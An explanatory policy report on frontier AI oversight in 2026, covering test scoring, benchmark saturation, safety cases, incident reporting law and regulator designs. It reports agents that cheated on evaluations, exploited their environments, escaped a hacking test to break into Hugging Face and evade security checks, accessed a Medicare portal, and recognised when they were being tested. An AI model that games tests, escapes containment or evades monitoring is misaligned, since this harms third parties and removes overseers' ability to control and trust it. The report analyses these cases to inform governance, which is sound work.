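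The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

More than one of these rules is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the standard is meant to measure honest work. But if the concern is what a model might do against its developer's wishes, its ability to get around restrictions is part of the danger, and scoring cheating as failure makes the model look safer. A standard that set the limit without the scoring rule would let whoever ran the test choose the rule, and that might be the developer.

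METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a 24-hour limit would have been hard to apply in any case.

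The wording of a task can affect a test's result as much as the scoring does, so a developer could truthfully report very different rates for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

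### Benchmarks that wear out

A standard that names a benchmark takes on that benchmark's faults. Kaur reviewed eight test sets cited as evidence of safety and found that they don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a perfect score on them wouldn't show that it refuses harmful ones. The largest set in the review, a Chinese version of SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Its makers removed questions containing highly sensitive keywords to avoid triggering companies' filters, which may have left out some of the most relevant questions.

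Even a good benchmark becomes *saturated* when nearly every new model gets nearly full marks. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model because recent models had saturated them, and Astra has now scored 99.99% on another. If a standard had specified the two retired tests, developers could keep passing them, but certificates based on them would no longer distinguish a safe model from a slightly less safe one.

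Saturation is worse in tests of dangerous ability, where full marks mean that the test can no longer rule the danger out. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do AI research by itself had saturated and stopped giving clear results, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Those staff may well have been right, but an auditor can't repeat their impressions the way it could repeat a test.

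Published scores can also be wrong because a developer ran the test incorrectly. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the test wrongly. It made the correction 19 days after publishing the system card, when the model was already out.

### Ways to get more from a test

Testers can repeat a test with new prompts, different staff and each new version of the model. This reduces the effect of chance and some of the dependence between trials, but it soon becomes expensive. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Kaur calculates that the regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to accept that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and about 92,000 to accept 0.005% rather than 0.01%. Beyond some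 point, the regulator would do better to ask for a different kind of evidence.

Monitoring a model after release can reveal failures that no affordable test would find, because it covers millions of real uses. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools. Before release, it approximated this by having Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's coding work in a simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

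That is a rate of 0.063%, or about 6,300 serious flags in 10 million similar tasks. The simulation was also not entirely convincing, since Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Monitoring real use avoids that problem, but it finds failures only after they have begun, and it can't cover copies of published weights. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

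A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets a developer combine tests with other evidence, and lets a critic find the weakest step. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case. It claims that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. The first claim gives little assurance without the second, and the second depends partly on whether the model recognises tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report's claims and evidence.

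A safety case can also go wrong by assuming that safeguards fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If both miss the same requests, 1% get past both, a hundred times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two rates. *R-BED* therefore uses the higher figure unless there is evidence of independence.

A standard can build in a margin by requiring action before a model reaches the level people consider dangerous. For a failure rate, it could require the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the limit. With a 1% limit, a developer would then need at least 299 trials without a failure. For a time horizon, it could compare the limit with the top of the confidence interval rather than the central estimate.

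Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a 24-hour limit however METR scored the cheating, because even the lowest estimate had an interval reaching 40 hours. The rule would also hold back some safe models, which would hurt their developers and customers. A developer could make this less likely by paying for a more precise test.

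## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test of the three tools

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had a published safety framework, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the EU's duties had applied for almost a year. The attack therefore gives some evidence of what the tools do when something goes wrong.

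### What happened

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the 27 June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
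| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
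| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents were looking for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

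Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

The basic facts are solid, because both companies confirm the intrusion and OpenAI had no reason to falsely admit that it missed warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood, an AI safety research group. The independent evidence is limited, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI is therefore the main source for what happened in May and June and for how the agents then attacked its own network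 until 19 July.

The explanation for the agents' behavior is partly inference. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and thinks this may have contributed. METR wants independent investigators to look into such causes. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

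The table applies the five questions to each tool as it stood that July.

| Question | OpenAI's safety framework | SB 53 and the AI Act | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did it bind? | OpenAI, by its own choice | OpenAI and its large rivals | Nobody, unless a law or contract required one |
| To what? | Safeguards before release, and earlier for the most dangerous models | Reporting certain incidents and, in the EU, reducing systemic risks | Keeping test systems apart from live ones, in general terms |
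| Who could see a breach? | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI first, and officials once somebody told them | A certifier, if OpenAI had hired one to look |
| What followed? | OpenAI paused some training and wrote new rules | Requests for information in the EU; no known penalty under SB 53 | No known consequence |
| Did compliance make harm less likely? | Not here, since the harm came from a safety test | No sign of it, though the EU couldn't yet enforce its rules | Unclear |

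### What OpenAI had promised, and what it did next

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous area. It required safeguards during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". If that rule still applied in July 2026, the framework may have required little for the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

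OpenAI's posts about the attack don't give that model's level. On 26 August the company wrote only that its upcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", which suggests that it hadn't rated the research model at the top level. OpenAI probably broke no explicit promise about models under test, but that is an inference.

OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test models before release, and this test was the kind of work it had promised. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It monitored models' written reasoning during much of its training, but hadn't extended that monitoring to these tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A company can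 keep a promise to test for dangerous abilities without making the tests safe, and more realistic tests may be more dangerous.

Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, paused some of its training, and began notifying the owners of other online accounts its models had used. Under stricter rules, it now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

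The 30-minute rule is much more precise than anything in the White House commitments. But nobody outside OpenAI can see whether staff pause a test after half an hour, and the company could change the rule at any time. If OpenAI wrote the rule into the framework that SB 53 requires, California could seek a penalty for a breach.

### Whether California's law applied

SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack only if it was a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded in July that it arguably wasn't. Without deaths, injuries or very large damage, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and all three of its conditions must hold:

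1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that they had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which makes this easier to argue.
2. **The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met.
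3. **The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and nobody had suffered physical injury. But OpenAI has since called the attack evidence that its models could cause loss-of-control incidents, and a prosecutor could quote that.

The case for a duty to report therefore looks stronger now than it did in July, though it is still uncertain. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

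A duty to report would have changed little after 20 July. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. Its account was also much fuller than SB 53 requires, which is little more than a date and a short description.

A reporting duty with an earlier trigger might have mattered more. If California had required a report whenever an agent under test reached the internet without permission, the deadline, counting from late May, would have fallen around the middle of June, about four weeks before the attack. California's officials couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop, but to file the report, somebody at the company would have had to tell its lawyers and managers. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of what its staff had already seen.

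### OpenAI's proposal to change the law

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The company wants the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such incidents would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

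The request implies that OpenAI doesn't think SB 53 already requires such monitoring. That fits the view that the attack fell outside the law, but the request isn't an admission of that, because a company can ask for a clearer rule without conceding what the current one means.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the request breaks with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. But OpenAI had something to gain, because it was already extending its own monitoring, so the amendment might cost it little and a less prepared rival more. That is a reason to read the details carefully, but the proposal could still be good.

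OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that monitoring models' reasoning offers much practical protection, since recognising trouble in one transcript is far easier than raising the right alarms across millions. On 27 June, a tool did raise an alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. The amendment would therefore do more good if it also specified who must stop a test and when.

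### How other officials responded

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. The act would have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but didn't know that it needed to until 19 July, when it began doing so.

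The Next Web reports that fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. California sued under older law.

OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before the public learned of it, so no later than 21 July. The Commission could not yet compel answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including which models had caused the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days later, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that officials still lacked a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their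 agents were doing.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The same people said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies to its requests.

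Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model being tested, and Küsters thinks this attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI says that the unreleased research model led the attack, but that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for research before a model reaches the market is a weaker defence for OpenAI on that part of the attack.

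### Whether a standard covered the test

ISO/IEC 27002, an international guide to information security, already had one control on keeping development, test and live systems separate and another on dividing networks. These controls mainly protect a company's live systems from unfinished software and careless staff, and weren't written for software that searches for a way out of its test environment.

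It is less clear whether any published standard specifically covered isolating AI agents during a test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported that the security firm's experts still considered it an open question which standards and controls the industry should adopt. This suggests that the industry had no accepted standard, though one may have been published.

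A standard might not have prevented the escape. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. An auditor checking for a validation record would have found one. A standard would have been more useful if it had been designed for cases where agents get out, and had required monitoring, a named person with authority to stop the test, and a record of each decision to continue.

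### A slower disclosure in Australia

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about another incident, which Bot Mutiny lists among those involving the company's agents. The chronology is less well documented than that of the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

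The government therefore heard about the access 84 days after it happened. The exact date of discovery is not available, but OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the access and the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied.

| Rule | If OpenAI discovered the access on 1 August | If it discovered it on 31 August | Would the rule have applied? |
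|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not, unless the access injured someone |
| New York, 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | Probably not, and the act wasn't yet in force |
| EU code of practice, 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | Only if the breach was serious and the EU rules covered the model |

New York's deadline would have shortened the delay most, by between 7 and 37 days, but only with a broader definition of an incident. California's might not have shortened it at all. None of these rules would have required a report to Canberra, because reports under the state laws go to state officials and reports under the EU code go to the AI Office. A rule that helped Australia would have to make the developer notify the organisation its agent had broken into, whatever country that organisation was in.

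Even that rule would not have shortened the longest part of the delay, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the access. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty could have shortened that part if the monitoring had worked.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the Hugging Face case shows voluntary disclosure working. OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after discovering its role, although the law may not have required it to say anything. It then published a 37-page report and let outsiders write a 91-page one. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, perhaps because OpenAI's example had led them to check for escapes of their own or made it harder to stay silent. Laseter, a business professor quoted by UVA Darden, argues that policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure, and warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering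 information.

The argument is right about detail. The public learned much more from OpenAI than it would have from an SB 53 report, and engineers at other companies could use the information.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of whether a company would disclose an incident it could keep quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI had to consider that it might be identified anyway. OpenAI had not told the public about the warnings of May and June, when no victim had come forward. The Australian case is a better test, because the government there apparently didn't know until OpenAI told it. OpenAI did so at least ten days after finding out. If a company never admits an incident that nobody else has noticed, the public can't count it, so the known disclosures may make the voluntary system look better than it is.

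OpenAI's openness also drew subpoenas and a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The next developer to find such an incident may therefore choose not to disclose it. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would remove part of that disadvantage, and a company could still publish more than the law required.

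## Who should hold the authority

A developer and an outside evaluator may look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. In the United States, the developer usually makes the final decision. Critics of that arrangement disagree about when it should change, because some think voluntary promises prepare the way for law while others think they substitute for it. They also disagree about which body should decide instead.

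### Should promises come before law?

The argument for starting with promises runs as follows:

1. Rules written before people understand a danger tend to miss it or go out of date.
2. Voluntary practice shows which precautions work.
3. Legislators can then turn those precautions into law.
4. There is time to do this before a disaster.

Anthropic acted on this argument for several years. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. An early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company backed laws that mainly required disclosure. Wildeford adds that a bad rule can do lasting damage. For example, reviews under the main US environmental law sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean-energy projects.

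This is a good reason not to write a list of hacking tests into a statute, but it is a much weaker argument against broad duties. In Wildeford's own example, a political consultant cloned President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 2010 law against disguising a caller's number to do harm. Congress hadn't foreseen deepfakes, but the law applied however the caller produced the voice. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors should likewise still apply as AI changes.

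Legislators can learn from voluntary practice which precautions are practicable. By 2025, California's legislature could see from developers' existing safety frameworks that such documents were. But companies try only the precautions they are willing to take. No leading developer has publicly offered an outsider a veto over its releases, so nobody has learned how a veto would work. Nobody has shown that the frameworks reduce harm either, so a precaution that seems to work may only be one that companies find acceptable.

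The best evidence for the argument is that California, New York and Illinois turned safety frameworks from promises into legal duties. Illinois also required yearly audits, which no earlier joint promise had included. But a promise may not become law if a company withdraws it before legislators act, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

The hardest question is whether there is enough time to respond. Wildeford notes that the Austin Dam's collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. People can learn from accidents this way only if the accidents stay fairly small. So far they have, and the AI break-ins of 2026 caused alarm but limited damage. But the technology leaves little time to respond. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says developers now produce new generations of models within weeks of each other (Los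 Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*, 2026).

Amodei now thinks that the time for disclosure alone has passed, and that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Anthropic can afford to comply with strict rules and might gain if they burdened its rivals. It still matters that he, a prominent user of the argument, always treated it as temporary. The argument was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2026 it justified only keeping the details of tests flexible, not leaving the decision to the developer.

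### Do promises displace law?

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Legislators act on a new technology mostly when the public presses them to.
2. A promise relieves the pressure, because politicians can present it as action.
3. When a law does come, it borrows the companies' terms.
4. Those terms are more lenient than the ones legislators would have chosen.

Events in Australia support the first step. On 10 November 2026, two months after OpenAI told the government that an agent had entered a health portal, ministers announced that they would legislate. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require frontier developers to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator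 enforcing these duties through "significant penalties". There is no draft law yet.

The evidence that promises relieve pressure is mixed. In its favour, the White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information. In July, TechCentral, a South African technology site, quoted Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who warned that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

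The 2023 White House commitments didn't stop President Biden from acting. Three months later, he ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, which went beyond their promise to share information. That requirement ended after the 2024 election, when President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term.

The accord of September 2026 did not stop Congress from working on legislation either. By 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills or drafts on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. In Britain, the prime minister was preparing to discuss international action on AI at the G20 in the same month that the King launched his voluntary principles. Legislators might have moved even faster without the promises,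 but it is impossible to tell because the accidents of 2026 were raising the pressure at the same time.

The evidence that lawmakers borrowed companies' terms is stronger than the evidence that companies' promises made the laws lenient. All three state acts require developers to follow a framework but let each developer choose its own risk thresholds. The industry helped weaken New York's original bill, but companies would have lobbied against it even if they had never promised anything. Their existing frameworks probably did give them an easy alternative to propose.

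The state acts therefore support both arguments. Legislators drew a workable text from the companies' promises, but that text left the most important decision with the companies. The displacement argument is more convincing as a prediction of what the law will leave out than as a prediction that no law will come.

### Four proposals for who decides

Amodei wants a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private version of that body. The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves with outside auditors.

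| Design | Who would have to take part | Who could stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Every developer above a legal threshold | The government | A proposal, with similar powers in three bills |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Volunteers at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody at first, later the body | A proposal; a draft White House order stalled |
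| Private standards authority | Not settled | Nobody, on the published plans | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Self-policing with auditors | The six companies that signed the accord | The company itself | Auditors due by 31 December |

### A federal agency that can block a model

Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

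He also tries to answer the fear that a government would abuse this power. Officials could use it only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for the agency or for private organisations that it authorises and inspects.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, adds that the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by developers that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer with little revenue, which the state laws' revenue test misses. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic doesn't want Congress to override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one it proposes.

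OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, the outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Two leading developers had thus proposed outside evaluation, but they disagreed about whether a bad result should automatically have any consequences.

The three congressional texts side with Amodei on this point. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the regulator would work:

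- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, and like MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

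Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. An agency's legal power to say no does little good if the agency doesn't know when to use it.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

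The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, its worst recent failure, is a fair test of a design based on the agency. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, and on the 737 MAX, Boeing both chose and paid those employees.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Wrong sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

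The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but approved it because it relied on an incomplete account from Boeing, the company seeking approval. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Air travel also became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so delegation can't fully explain the safety failures. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

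An AI agency would probably depend on developers even more. Aircraft engineers broadly agree on what to check, while the people who understand a new frontier model mostly work for the company that trained it. Amodei's testers would at least be outsiders, which would reduce the conflict of interest that Boeing's employees faced.

But using outsiders wouldn't solve the problem of the late change to MCAS. If a developer gives its model new tools or further training after the test and tells nobody, the approval no longer covers the model on sale. A power to block releases therefore needs a duty to report such changes, and evaluators close enough to notice unreported ones. SAFE's government evaluators inside companies might be close enough, but they would need protection against coming to see the project as the developer does after months in the same office.

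### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but its authority comes from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it.

1. **Membership is compulsory.** Almost every firm that trades shares for the American public has to join.
2. **The SEC controls the rules.** FINRA drafts them, and the SEC publishes most of them for comment and then approves or rejects them.
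3. **FINRA examines its members.** It can demand records and make staff answer questions, and it can ban people who refuse.
4. **It punishes breaches.** It can fine or suspend a firm, or expel it. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion ends the firm's business with the public.
5. **Firms can appeal.** A case goes from a hearing panel to an internal appeals council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

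In 2024, a federal appeals court issued a preliminary ruling that stopped FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably couldn't put a company out of business without government review.

FINRA can miss major fraud despite its powers. It and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his enormous fraud, which was in an investment advice business that FINRA said was outside its jurisdiction. The SEC did have jurisdiction, but it missed the fraud too.

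### Hassabis's version for AI

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis called for a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. The industry would mostly fund the body, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

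Hassabis's proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* follows the "promises first" argument. Developers would start by voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, developers anywhere would have to pass it to release a frontier model in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

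Hassabis would also define "frontier" models by their benchmark scores rather than by the computation used to train them. The rules would then cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But someone would have to test a model thoroughly before anyone knew whether the rules covered it, and a developer who wanted to avoid them would have little reason to help its model perform its best on the tests.

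The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Their support is easier to understand for the voluntary stage than for the compulsory one, for which Hassabis set no date. The review could become a burden. A company that released a new model every eight weeks and waited 30 days each time would have a model under review for more than half the year.

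Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, now chairs Google DeepMind, and intends to spend more time on policy.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to 李. The three developers then decided to go ahead "without government oversight", in the words of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

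Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide who is qualified to audit developers, but nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It might also specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, which would help auditors who now have to interpret words like "robust".

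In September, the working group still hadn't decided whether the authority would run its own tests or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members considered too small for the job. Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be in the first round of assessments. The group was considering former officials from both parties to lead the authority but hadn't approached all of them. By early December, nobody had publicly announced a launch.

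The table compares FINRA with a body that has no government backing.

| Feature | FINRA | A purely private body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | A developer can refuse to join, or leave |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC | By the body itself |
| Examinations | FINRA can demand records | Only as far as members agree |
| Fines | Enforceable under federal law | Only if members agree to them by contract |
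| Expulsion | Ends the firm's business with the public | The developer can carry on releasing models |
| Appeal | To the SEC and then a federal court | To an internal panel, or to a court over the contract |

The private body could write examinations, fines and an internal appeal into its membership contract. It couldn't make membership compulsory, give its own rules public approval or put a developer out of business. A member facing a large fine might resign, so the body would have the least authority over the developer it most needed to restrain.

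Customers could partly make up for this. If banks and insurers dealt only with members, an expelled company would lose their business. Wheeler argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said in TechCentral. A private authority would need to create similar consequences, and it would probably take years for enough customers to insist on membership.

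Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with these companies, but his concern about who writes the rules is serious. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google define "safe", they could easily choose tests that suit their own models, even if they mean well.

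### Self-policing with outside auditors

The Trump administration argues that the United States must develop AI without heavy regulation to stay ahead of China. Under the accord of September 2026, each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and hires an outsider to check its controls. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

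The Cato Institute defends this approach as flexible. It argues that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce companies' public promises, which would leave companies room to adapt and still give the government some power over those that break them. But Cato also points out that smaller developers had no say when the signatories shaped rules that may one day govern everyone. Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, called the approach "no substitute for hard law".

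The government also hasn't really given up control. In June, after researchers at Amazon got past one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the commerce secretary placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or protocol.

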